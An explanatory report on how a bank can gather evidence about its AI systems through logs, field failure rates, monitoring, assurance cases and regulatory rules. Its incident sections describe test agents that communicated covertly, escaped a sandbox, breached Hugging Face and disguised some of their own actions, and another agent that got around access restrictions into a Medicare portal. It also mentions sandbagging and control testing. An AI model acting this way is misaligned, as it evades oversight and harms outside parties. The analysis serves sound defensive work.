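A log is unreliable evidence if someone can edit it without being detected. One protection is to include in each entry a hash, a short code calculated from the previous entry, which links the two and reveals any later change to the earlier one. Digital signatures let an outsider check the record without relying on the bank's own system, but they can't correct an entry that was false when the software wrote it. Nian and colleagues report that a checkpoint which examined each tool call and wrote signed, linked records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, far less than a language model takes to respond.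 The checkpoint recorded which agent made the call but not the full chain of people and agents behind it.

### Whether logs answer an auditor's question

Solozobov tested how often people would be wrong to accept a log just because it exists. The test used 64 synthetic cases, covering eight kinds of record in eight conditions. In one condition the record was complete. In the others, Solozobov had removed or corrupted something specific, such as the policy, the chain of authority or the identity of the agent. Only the eight complete cases held enough evidence. Simple rules for accepting a record did badly:

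| Rule for accepting the record | Accepted | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---:|---:|
| A trace of the run exists | 56 | 48 |
| The record has a valid format | 56 | 48 |
| A ledger entry exists | 40 | 32 |
| Four standard kinds of document all exist | 8 | 0 |
| The record passes a check designed for its type | 8 | 0 |

The first rule was therefore wrong in 75% of all cases and the ledger rule in 50%. Solozobov deliberately made 56 of the 64 cases incomplete, so these figures do not estimate how many real logs are inadequate. The last two rules' perfect results may not carry over to real records, since a company can have all four documents and still lack the approval for one payment. Solozobov's own method also accepted no inadequate records, but it classified only 56% of the individual properties correctly.

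In a related pilot, *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) examined the formats that agent software produces, using one worked example from each of six widely used systems, including those of Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. Depending on the system, an investigator could fully recover between 43% and 86% of seven properties. The agent's reasoning was a gap across the systems. One example per system is too few to rank them, and the examples came with Solozobov's software rather than from real use. But the bank can easily repeat the exercise on its own agent by giving an auditor the log of a staged refund and asking the eight questions above.

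If the logs are missing, little can replace them. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides statistical signals in the text each agent writes. In tests, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. The bank would have to install the method in advance, and it could not show whether anyone had approved a payment.

### Explaining an output and accounting for an action

Explaining an output means establishing why the system produced it. Accounting for an action means establishing what happened, whether it was allowed and who is responsible. The bank can do either without the other. If the agent pays a refund that an employee approved under the right policy, the bank can account for the payment without knowing why the model proposed it. If the agent pays $420 without approval because of an old note about the hotel, the payment is unauthorised even if the bank can fully explain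 it.

For a single disputed payment, a record of authority and tool calls usually matters more than an explanation of what caused the model's output, and it is much easier to capture. The bank should still keep the written reasoning, but label it as text the model generated, not as the established reason for the payment.

Accounts are less useful for finding a pattern across customers, such as the unequal demands for proof described earlier, because each log, read alone, may show a permitted request.

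Dykstra points out that a colleague who approves a change can be questioned and sanctioned, but nobody is responsible for an agent's approval unless the organisation has assigned that responsibility. If a second agent reviews refunds at the bank, the log should therefore also name the employee who answers for that agent's decisions.

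## Evidence from systems in use

A log lets the bank explain a single refund, and months of logs let it count how often its systems fail with real customers. Unlike tests, which cover only the disputes and attacks that the bank thought of, this field evidence also covers new kinds of fraud, a vendor's unannounced update and customers who act unexpectedly. However, it arrives after the harm and includes only the failures that somebody notices.

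### Counts, exposure and versions

Twelve unauthorised payments would be alarming in 1,000 disputes but much less so in a million. The bank therefore needs a count of failures $N$, under a fixed definition, and a measure of exposure $x$, meaning how much the system was used. The estimated failure rate is

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{N}{x}.$$

Pan and colleagues suggest measuring exposure in miles, hours of work or tool calls, depending on the system. The choice of unit can change the conclusion. If an update doubles the number of tool calls per dispute, failures per call can halve even though customers experience as many failures as before.

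The bank also has to record which version of the agent was running. Suppose the refund agent made 12 unauthorised payments in 40,000 disputes, the bank repaired the prompt, and the agent then made 4 in 20,000. The rate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per 1,000 disputes, but the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of almost 80% to a doubling, so the bank can't yet tell whether the repair worked. Without a record of versions, the bank would know only that the agent made 16 unauthorised payments in 60,000 disputes, and would have no evidence about the repair.

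Outside assessments also apply to particular versions. Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* describes an independent assessment of a product that blocks agents' unauthorised actions. The findings apply only to version 26.2 and concern whether the product can protect itself, not whether it stops every harmful action.

*Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) argues that periodic audits cannot keep pace with agents and organisations should collect evidence from their controls continuously. Continuous collection works well for facts that software can check, such as whether every payment passed through the gate, but a person often still has to decide whether a refund was due.

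### Disengagements per mile

Pan and colleagues demonstrate the method on self-driving cars. Companies that test such cars on California's public roads report disengagements, in which the car leaves autonomous mode. The data cover four companies from December 2017 to November 2019 and contain 479 disengagements:

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | 95% interval for the change |
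|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% | −4% to +5% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, because its cars drove about 2.7 million miles. Zoox's cars drove about 98,000 miles, and its rate was seven times Waymo's. The rates don't rank the software fairly either, because a company that tests on harder streets or tells its safety drivers to take over sooner will have more disengagements per mile.

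To estimate the trend, Pan and colleagues model a company's disengagements in month $t$ as a Poisson count with mean

$$\mu_t = x_t\,e^{\alpha + \beta t},$$

where $x_t$ is the number of miles driven that month. The rate changes by a factor of $e^\beta$ each month, so a negative $\beta$ means improvement.

A Poisson model assumes that events occur independently, which makes the variance of the count equal to its mean. Real failures often cluster, because one faulty update or a week of bad weather can cause several. Suppose a company expects 40 disengagements a month. If they are independent, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{40} \approx 6.3$. If they always come in groups of four, the company expects ten groups, and the standard deviation is $4\sqrt{10} \approx 12.6$, so the same 40 events carry much less information about the failure rate.

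The size of this effect can be estimated from how far the monthly counts $N_t$ scatter around the model. With $n$ months and two fitted parameters,

$$\hat\phi = \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_t \frac{(N_t-\mu_t)^2}{\mu_t}.$$

A value of $\hat\phi$ near 1 fits the Poisson assumption, and when the value is larger, the standard errors are multiplied by $\sqrt{\hat\phi}$. Waymo's value was 2.03, which raised the standard error of its trend from 0.011 to 0.016. Waymo seemed to be improving slightly before this correction, but with the larger error the data are compatible with no change, and Pan and colleagues recommend that the company keep monitoring instead of reporting progress. Cruise and Pony AI still show improvement after the correction, and Cruise's fitted rate fell by about 80% over the two years.

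The correction doesn't explain why the events cluster, and it ignores differences between individual cars. The disengagement count is also an imperfect measure of danger, because it stays the same when a car does something hazardous and nobody takes over. Pan and colleagues warn against adding collisions to the count, because collisions are rarer and more severe.

### Drift in the fraud classifier

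The bank has plenty of exposure data for its fraud classifier, but the failures take time to appear. Suppose it processes a million payments a week and normally lets through 200 frauds. It knows from past records that customers report 40% of these within a week and 90% within four weeks. Then thieves find a new method, and the true number of missed frauds rises to 250 a week.

After one week the bank has about 100 reports. Compared with the usual final total of 200, that looks like an excellent week. The bank should instead divide by the share it expects to have received:

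| Time since the payments | Reports | Expected share | Estimated total | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 week | 100 | 40% | 250 | about 200 to 300 |
| 4 weeks | 225 | 90% | 250 | about 217 to 283 |

Using that week's payments alone, the bank must wait about a month before it can be confident that missed fraud has risen. These intervals assume that frauds are independent, so they are too narrow if one gang is responsible for many of them. The estimate also assumes that customers report fraud as quickly as before. If the thieves switch to small charges that people overlook, the bank will underestimate missed fraud for longer. A classifier can also influence the labels used to evaluate it, as the sepsis model's alerts may have done.

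While the bank waits for labels, it can compare each day's inputs and scores with earlier ones. It should judge changes by their size, because with a million payments almost any change is statistically significant. A rise in foreign payments from 10.0% to 10.2% is more than six standard errors but is probably harmless. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A weekly test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year. Pan and colleagues therefore advise choosing the method based on the consequences of false alarms and late detection.

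They also list errors on sentinel cases, a fixed set of known cases, as a warning sign. The bank could rescore the same 1,000 old payments every morning. An unchanged classifier should give them the same scores, so a difference means somebody has changed the model or a data feed has broken. This check takes little effort and gives immediate results, but it can't detect a change in what thieves do.

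### Sampling the assistant's answers

Customers eventually notice most fraud on their cards, but a customer who gets a false answer about a fee may never find out. Complaints reveal only some of the assistant's errors, so the bank has to look for the rest. If the assistant gives 50,000 answers a month and staff find 10 false ones in a random sample of 500, the estimated error rate is 2%, with an interval from 1.0% to 3.6%, or 500 to 1,800 false answers a month.

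Staff will find more errors if they concentrate on suspicious answers, but the bank must then weight the results. Suppose a judge model flags 5% of answers, and staff grade 250 flagged and 250 unflagged ones. They find 100 false answers in the flagged group and one in the other. The raw share of false answers in the sample is 20%, but the estimate for all answers is

$$0.05 \times \frac{100}{250} + 0.95 \times \frac{1}{250} \approx 2.4\%.$$

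The single error in the unflagged group matters because that group contains 47,500 answers. The group's true error rate could be as high as 2.2%, which would bring the overall rate to about 4%. A bank that graded only flagged answers would have no estimate of the error rate among unflagged ones.

Other checks are faster than grading. The bank can ask the assistant the same 200 questions every day, and track how often the assistant declines to answer and how often customers ask for a person. A sudden jump may mean the vendor has updated the model. The bank should then start a new count.

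### Monitoring actions, permissions and reversals

Monitoring the refund agent can sometimes prevent harm as well as measure it. Pan and colleagues want the execution gate to check tool calls, including credential requests and outgoing messages. They add a separate monitor that looks for sequences of steps that are ordinary individually but together do not fit the task. The response increases with the severity of the risk, from extra logging to a pause, an employee's approval, a block or complete isolation of the system.

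Monitoring also supplies counts, though a rise in any of them can have more than one cause:

| Count | Exposure | What a rise might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Payments the gate refused | Payments the agent proposed | The agent ignores its limit more often, or customers bring larger disputes |
| Requests for records unrelated to the dispute | Tool calls | Someone is planting instructions, or a new prompt is unclear |
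| Refunds that employees reversed | Refunds that employees checked | The agent makes more mistakes, or employees have become stricter |

The exposure for reversals is the number of decisions checked, which is easy to confuse with the number made. Suppose the agent pays 20,000 refunds, and employees check a random 1,000 and reverse 30. The estimated error rate is 30 in 1,000, or 3%, whereas dividing by all 20,000 would give 0.15%. At 3%, about 570 of the 19,000 unchecked refunds would also be wrong.

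Permissions need monitoring even when nothing goes wrong. If the agent has not used its voucher tool in six months, the bank can remove it without losing anything. According to Biometric Update, interim guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre calls for permissions limited to what a task needs, a separate identity for each agent, tamper-proof logs and a way to halt agents immediately.

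### False text in service

The bank can also learn from failures elsewhere. *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a British Columbia tribunal decided in February 2024, concerned inaccurate information that the airline's chatbot had given about bereavement fares. Deloitte Australia's report for the Australian government contained apparent AI-generated errors, including references to nonexistent works and an invented quotation from a court. The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that the firm would refund part of its fee.

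Pan and colleagues place both the airline chatbot case and the Deloitte case mainly at the lowest of their four diagnostic levels, the technical component. In each case, the model produced unsupported text and people took it to be reliable. Simple tests might have revealed either problem. An airline can ask its chatbot about each kind of fare and compare the answers with its published rules. A consultancy can look up every reference before it delivers a report. That check takes no knowledge of AI, so the Deloitte case looks like a failure of review as much as of the model.

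### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit security flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, intending them to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents instead found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of the agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack.

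The agents rarely gave up, though many were working on tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198.

OpenAI ran this test without the system prompts, safety classifiers and automatic review of actions that it uses in its products, partly because it wanted to measure what the models could do without restrictions. It also did not run its monitors of the models' written reasoning. In a later experiment, ChatGPT's normal prompt and scaffold reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also calculates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the investigation.

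An alert might not have been enough. On 27 June, a security tool had flagged unusual activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board in the same kind of test. OpenAI states in its technical report that the staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. An internal team had seen similar behaviour in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the report that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings.

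OpenAI had tested the isolated environment beforehand, but the agents combined flaws that nobody knew about. A trial with deliberately impossible tasks might have revealed more by showing whether agents stop and report the problem or look for a way out. Records of earlier training runs already contained some of this behaviour.

The two accounts differ somewhat on why the agents attacked. OpenAI reports that a primary reason was to search for solutions online, while METR concludes that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI partly agrees with METR, as it also reports that most agents already had the correct answer but expected the scorer to reject it. The reason for the attacks affects which fix would work, since hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that already have them.

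METR's evidence has limits too. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, the agents had disguised some of their own actions.

### The Medicare portal

A month earlier, another OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, the agent entered the portal on 19 June and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it accessed patient records.

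This agent also lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. A suitable earlier test would have asked it a research question whose answer was behind an access restriction on a simulated website. The agent would pass if it reported that the data were not public and fail if it tried to get around the restriction.

Both OpenAI and the Australian government were slow to detect the breach. OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, almost eight weeks after it happened, following a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed the Australian agency on 10 September, and staff there took almost 36 hours to notice the message. The prime minister said the investigation would also examine why government systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

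### From an incident to a rate

One well-documented incident proves that a failure is possible, and good records can show how it arose. It does not reveal how common the failure is. If $d$ is the probability that someone detects and reports a failure, then

$$\text{expected reports} = \lambda \times x \times d.$$

The number of reports can triple because systems fail more often, people use them more, or investigators look harder. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that, after the Medicare case, investigators found the incident had also affected other federal and state data repositories. This finding raised the known total without requiring a new failure.

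An estimate of how often incidents like the Medicare breach occur should count only runs in which an agent could reach an outside website and had some reason to get past a restriction. There may be far fewer of these than OpenAI's "billions" of runs. The review may also have missed incidents. Even if it caught every incident and the number of relevant runs were known, a single event would be compatible with an expected number anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6.

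The 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack do not solve this problem because they shared discoveries and influenced one another, so their failures are closer to one failure than to 700 independent ones. Researchers could use several such attacks to estimate how strongly failures cluster, as with the cars, but one attack is not enough.

Collections of incidents are still useful for finding causes. METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The bank can turn such cases into tests. It could give its refund agent a dispute that the available records cannot settle, and check whether the agent passes it to an employee or looks for records it has no permission to read.

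### When a person checks the output

The consequence of an error depends on who can stop it. If the refund agent only recommends refunds, a wrong recommendation costs money only if an employee accepts it. If the agent is wrong in 10% of disputes and employees catch a share $c = 80\%$ of its errors, 2% of disputes end in a wrong refund. If the agent pays refunds by itself, all of its errors take effect, and a later check helps only if the bank can get the money back. The assistant also only gives advice, but it gives it to customers, who usually asked because they did not know the answer and so are poorly placed to catch an error.

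The share $c$ may be lower than managers assume, and giving reviewers better information will not necessarily raise it. In Martin-Boyle and colleagues' experiment, marking unsupported claims lowered people's trust in a model's text but not their reliance on it. The experiment does not give a value for $c$.

If the bank plants 30 wrong recommendations among the real ones and employees catch 24, the estimate of $c$ is 80%, with an interval from 61% to 92%. Over that interval, with the agent's 10% error rate, between 0.8% and 3.9% of disputes would end in a wrong refund. The bank should repeat the measurement after employees have worked with the agent for some months, in case they have become less careful.

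The default also matters when a reviewer is busy or unsure. Since the breach, OpenAI expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The bank can apply the same principle by holding each payment until an employee approves it, although customers will wait longer when staff are short of time.

Pan and colleagues recommend limiting early use to tasks that a person confirms, and restricting irreversible actions until the controls have worked in the field. Each approval or rejection during this period also gives the bank data on the quality of the agent's work. These data are biased if employees tend to accept what the agent recommends. The bank should therefore have employees decide a random sample of disputes without seeing the agent's recommendations, then compare their decisions with the agent's.

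## Assurance cases and the rules regulators apply

The bank now has trial results, attack reports, a proof about its gate and some field data, but none of these settles whether the refund agent should go live. An assurance case is a written argument that connects such evidence to a claim about the system. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a structure in which evidence supports narrow claims, which together support broader ones, up to a single top claim. Railway and nuclear engineers call an assurance case about safety a safety case.

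### A case for the refund agent

Suppose the bank wants to claim that version 7 of the agent will lose at most $150,000 over the next three months on wrong refunds that no employee approved. It expects 10,000 disputes in that time. The execution gate limits unapproved payments to $300 per dispute and $15,000 per day.

The argument divides the losses into ordinary mistakes and attacks. If at most 4% of disputes end in a wrong refund, and none costs more than $300, ordinary mistakes cost at most $120,000. If one attack succeeds and staff stop it within two days, it costs at most $30,000:

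$$10{,}000 \times 4\% \times \$300 + 2 \times \$15{,}000 = \$150{,}000.$$

Each part of this sum is a subclaim, and the bank records its doubts next to the evidence:

| Subclaim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| At most 4% of disputes end in a wrong refund | 3 wrong refunds in 200 staged disputes | Real customers may argue better than simulated ones |
| Without approval, no dispute yields over $300 and no day over $15,000 | Proof of the gate's rule, tests with simultaneous payments, list of every route to the payment system | Somebody may have left a route off the list |
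| Staff stop an attack within two days | Two unannounced drills | Both drills took place in ordinary working weeks |
| At most one attack succeeds in three months | Hired testers made 2,000 attempts and obtained no forbidden refund | Other testers might succeed |

Engineers call such a doubt a defeater because it could defeat the argument if true. The sum shows how much each defeater matters. If the real rate of wrong refunds is 6%, ordinary mistakes could cost $180,000, and the argument no longer supports the top claim. The bank can reduce this doubt by having employees approve every refund for the first month and counting the agent's errors. An overlooked payment route would be worse, because the losses would have no upper limit.

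The last subclaim is the weakest, because a search can find no attacks even when many exist. The bank could allow for three successful attacks instead of one, which would raise the limit to $210,000. The higher limit is less attractive, but the evidence supports it better.

Bloomfield and Rushby want a strong case to be indefeasible, meaning roughly that no remaining doubt could overturn its conclusion. They also want critics to argue against it. The refund case does not meet this standard, but it shows the bank what to investigate next. It also covers only one kind of harm, so the bank needs a second case about refunds that are due.

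The bank can use a hazard analysis to find harms it has overlooked. In one common method, engineers take each output of a system and ask what would happen if it were late, wrong or absent. For AI, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding "is a lie", "is biased" and "is offensive". Asking what would happen if the message "your refund is on its way" were a lie, for example, leads engineers to consider a case in which the gate refused the payment but the agent sent the message anyway.

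An assurance case can also be a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that the aircraft's long record meant it was safe. A bank that writes its case after announcing a launch date runs the same risk. Someone who loses nothing if the launch is cancelled should review the case.

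### Confidence in the model or in what surrounds it

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two ways to build an assurance case. In the trustworthiness perspective, developers seek confidence in the AI component itself through careful training, testing and analysis. In the dependability perspective, they assume little about that component and rely on guards, backups and means of recovery around it. Bloomfield and Rushby treat these as the ends of a spectrum, and a case's position on it depends on how much of its argument relies on the AI behaving well.

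They prefer the dependability end partly because a test without failures is limited evidence that a system will keep working. If a system runs for $n$ hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, it has only about an even chance of running another $n$ hours without failing.

A simplified calculation shows how much other reasons for confidence can add to such a test. Let $q$ be the probability, before the test, that a component is free of faults. Let $x$ be the probability that a faulty version would pass the test. If the component passes, the probability that it fails during an equally long period of use is

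$$\frac{(1-q)\,x\,(1-x)}{q + (1-q)\,x}.$$

Nobody knows $x$, so a cautious engineer assumes the value that gives the worst result. With $q = 95\%$, the probability of failure is at most 1.3%, or 3.6% over a period ten times as long as the test. With $q = 10\%$, it could be as high as 52% even over the shorter period.

The gate is a short program with a proof, so 95% confidence that it has no faults may be reasonable. For the language model, that confidence, $q$, is zero because the agent has already paid three wrong refunds in the trial. An engineer who is wrongly confident in the gate will get a reassuring but meaningless number.

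Which approach works best depends on whether ordinary software can recognise a failure. It can't recognise the fraud classifier's mistakes, because a guard that could identify them would itself be a better classifier. But the bank can test the classifier directly against a modest claim, so it is reasonable to rely on the model itself. The bank can also add a way to recover from mistakes, such as letting a customer confirm a blocked payment by phone.

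The assistant is harder to guard because checking whether an answer is true requires understanding it, so the guard would usually have to be another language model. The two models may miss the same errors, and Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to validate that the models' failures are independent. The bank can give part of the job to ordinary software, such as a filter that blocks any fee not in the bank's price list. This would stop an invented fee but not a real fee quoted to a customer who doesn't have to pay it.

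The bank needs both approaches for the refund agent. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, ordinary software can guard an unmanned aircraft that has to stay inside a permitted area. A conventional navigation system detects when the aircraft is about to leave and overrides the AI. A self-driving car has no guard that simple. Ordinary software can keep the agent's refunds below $300, as it keeps the aircraft inside its area, but judging whether a refund is due is like driving the car in that no simple guard can check it.

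Guards also have drawbacks. Automatic emergency braking prevents some collisions, but it is abrupt and covers only some kinds of accident. A gate set at $50 would greatly reduce the cost of the agent's mistakes, but employees would have to handle most of the disputes.

Sometimes changing what the system is supposed to do makes a good guard possible. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own track, so it does not need sophisticated perception. The bank could similarly require the agent to send refunds only to the card originally charged. Ordinary software can enforce this rule, which would prevent a planted instruction from directing money to a stranger's account.

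### AMLAS and models trained by someone else

For supervised models, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York set out a detailed method in 2021 called AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. It has six stages, each of which produces evidence and part of the argument. The bank could follow all six for its fraud classifier, but not for a language model that it buys:

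| Stage | Fraud classifier | Bought-in language model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | State what the classifier must do to keep fraud losses within limits | The bank can do the same for the assistant or agent |
| 2. Requirements | At least 80% of fraud caught, under 0.4% of honest payments blocked | Possible for false fees, harder for misleading answers |
| 3. Data | Show that the payments used are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | No counterpart at the bank, because the vendor chose the data |
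| 4. Learning | Record design choices and internal tests | No counterpart for the model, though the bank can record how it developed the prompt |
| 5. Verification | Test on data that the developers have not used | Possible with private questions and staged disputes |
| 6. Deployment | Test the classifier in the payment system and log its errors | Possible, but with tools, permissions and memory to cover as well |

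The gaps at stages 3 and 4 weaken the whole argument. The bank can argue that the classifier should work on foreign payments because the training data contain enough of them, and then confirm this with a test. For the language model, the bank can rely only on the test. Even if the assistant does well on 300 questions about current accounts, the bank knows nothing about the training data that would help it predict how the assistant will handle mortgages.

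The gap at stage 2 has a different cause. Unlike a fraud label, which is either right or wrong, "not misleading" depends on what a particular customer needed to know. The bank has to replace that phrase with requirements staff can grade consistently, such as "mentions every exemption that applies to the customer's account", and each replacement leaves out part of the original meaning.

Buyers were using software they couldn't inspect before machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby compare their approach with methods for using commercial products and "Software Of Uncertain Pedigree" in critical systems, where engineers also placed safeguards around a component they did not trust. A vendor can supply some of the missing information by sharing its test reports and describing its data. But these documents mostly let the bank check what the vendor claims to have done, not whether the vendor did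 it well.

### Developers' safety cases

AI developers and researchers have adapted safety cases to argue that a powerful model will not cause a catastrophe such as a major cyberattack. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) divide these arguments into four kinds: that the model is unable to cause the harm, that controls would prevent it, that the model would behave well even though it could cause the harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge the model safe. The argument from controls is close to Bloomfield and Rushby's dependability perspective, and the argument from good behaviour is close to their trustworthiness perspective.

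An argument from inability is the simplest of these. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans and colleagues (2024) start from ways a model could help with a cyberattack, identify the abilities each would require, and test for them. If the model fails tasks that are easier than a real attack, it probably can't carry out the attack. The argument is weak if the tester used a poor scaffold or the model deliberately underperformed. It also may not hold for the next model, which may succeed where the last one failed.

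An argument from control can hold even if the model is capable of causing harm and intends to. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that works inside an AI company and might try to leak sensitive data. A team of testers makes the model behave as a skilled saboteur, and the company measures how often its safeguards stop the leak. The main doubt is whether the real model could find a strategy that the testers missed. The Hugging Face breach shows why this matters, because the agents found a way out of an isolated environment that OpenAI had tested.

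None of these cases would answer the bank's question. A developer could show convincingly that its model won't help to attack a power grid, while the refund agent that runs on it pays 4% of disputes wrongly. But the bank could use the same methods, having its testers control the agent directly and try to extract as much money as possible without triggering an alert. This would test the $30,000 limit on losses from an attack even if nobody finds a planted instruction that works.

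### When evidence expires

All these cases describe a system at a particular time. Pan and colleagues recommend a written "reliability case" that states its own refresh triggers, because evidence expires when the model, the documents it draws on or the tools change. For the refund case, the effects differ by component:

| Change | What the bank can no longer rely on | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
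| The vendor updates the language model | The 4% limit on wrong refunds; the attack tests | The gate's limits |
| An employee rewords the prompt | The same two results, unless a new trial confirms them | The gate's limits |
| The bank adds a tool that issues vouchers | The list of payment routes; the trial; the attack tests | The proof of the gate's rule for payments that pass through it |
| The bank raises the gate's limit from $300 to $500 | The sum, and any trial result that depended on the old limit | The drills, if the daily limit stays the same |

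The last change doesn't alter the model, but ordinary mistakes could now cost $200,000 even if the agent still wrongly pays only 4% of disputes. That is more than the claim allows, even without an attack. Steptoe similarly says that, under the regulator's framework, a change in an agent's authority or its access to customer data may alter its risk even if the model stays the same.

Evidence can also become outdated when nobody changes the system. A new attack may spread online, or customers may learn which stories persuade the agent. Bloomfield and Rushby describe safety performance indicators, which attach a threshold to a minor claim so that a breach gives early warning about a major one. In their example, a self-driving car should stay at least one metre from pedestrians, and frequent breaches suggest that something is wrong before the car hits anyone. The bank could set a threshold for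 how often the agent proposes a payment the gate has to refuse. If the agent exceeds it, the gate still works, but the assumptions about the agent may no longer hold.

An agent with memory is hard to assure because it changes itself with every note that affects its later decisions. Pan and colleagues would requalify a self-improving system as a new version after each change it retains. That is sensible for occasional model updates, but the refund agent may save a hundred notes a day, too many to requalify it after each one. The bank could instead erase the notes after each dispute, or test agents that have been running for a month and make its claim about those.

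Frequent updates also prevent the bank from building on a good record. Aircraft makers can start with a claim that covers only the first year of use and extend it as the fleet flies without failures. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, 10,000 hours of testing, together with strong prior confidence, support the first 100,000 hours of operation. They note that this reasoning depends on the future resembling the past, so software updates need separate treatment. If the vendor replaces the bank's language model every three months, the record of the model's decisions restarts each time, while the gate's record continues.

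The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI-enabled medical device submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises it, the maker can make those changes without a new application each time. For example, a company could plan to retrain an eye-disease detector on images from a new camera and state how accurate the retrained detector must be.

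The bank could apply the same idea to small edits to its prompt, deciding in advance that each edit must be tested on 200 staged disputes, with at most three wrong refunds, before release. This would be harder for a vendor's update, because the bank doesn't know beforehand what will change. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a law firm's guide to AI contracts for banks, recommends formal change control whenever an agent gets more access, integrations or autonomy. Steptoe adds that a bank may want a contractual right to notice of material changes in a vendor's AI.

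### How US bank regulators divide the three systems

Regulators have to decide which of these systems their rules cover. In April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The fraud classifier clearly fits this definition. The guidance covers whether a model's design is conceptually sound, how its outputs compare with outcomes, and whether the bank monitors it and has assigned responsibility for it.

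The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so it does not cover the assistant or the refund agent. It also excludes deterministic rule-based software with no statistical theory behind it, such as the execution gate. It therefore covers only one of the four pieces of software in the bank's example.

The boundary is less clear for a language model that the bank uses only to label payments as fraudulent or legitimate. Its output is a quantitative estimate, which suggests it is covered, but the model is generative. The most sensible reading may be that the exclusion applies, because the bank still can't inspect the training. But it would be strange for the bank to validate the newer model less thoroughly than the existing classifier.

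The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies state that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Examiners already ask banks of every size how they govern the systems the guidance excludes, including agents, according to CIMCON's *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents* (2026), a vendor's blog post.

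In April the agencies also promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The request does not seem to have appeared by late November. Steptoe's mid-November account of the regulatory background mentions the April guidance and a September framework from state bank supervisors, but not the request. The FDIC has published a request that mentions agentic AI, but according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, it concerns how the FDIC examines banks' information technology.

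The OCC's framework of November 2026 draws its lines differently. It has four illustrative risk tiers. Steptoe lists the seven factors behind them:

- the consequences of a decision
- whether the bank can reverse it
- its effect on customers or finances
- the system's autonomy
- the sensitivity of the data
- whether the bank can explain the output
- the system's provenance

According to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), Tier 4 is for systems under human control with no exposed customer or financial data, while Tier 1 is for systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or finances. The refund agent would probably fall in or near Tier 1. If it only drafted recommendations for employees, it might belong in a lower-risk tier, even if it used the same language model. Greenberg Traurig notes that the framework prescribes neither a scoring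 formula nor fixed controls for each tier.

The framework's most useful idea for an assurance case is the purpose statement. According to Mayer Brown, the OCC suggests that a bank state in testable terms what a system may do, which data it may use and when a person must step in. An action outside that purpose may count as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. An example is the agent described earlier, which paid a refund the customer was due but without the required approval. Mayer Brown's example of a sensible boundary is a customer service agent that may answer questions but not issue refunds. Under that boundary, the bank's agent could not issue refunds at all.

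The OCC mostly uses permissive words such as "may" and "could", and it tells examiners that banks need not use the framework to assess themselves. It gives no maximum error rate for a payment agent, so a bank could document its agent thoroughly and still have no official answer on whether a 4% rate of wrong refunds is too high.

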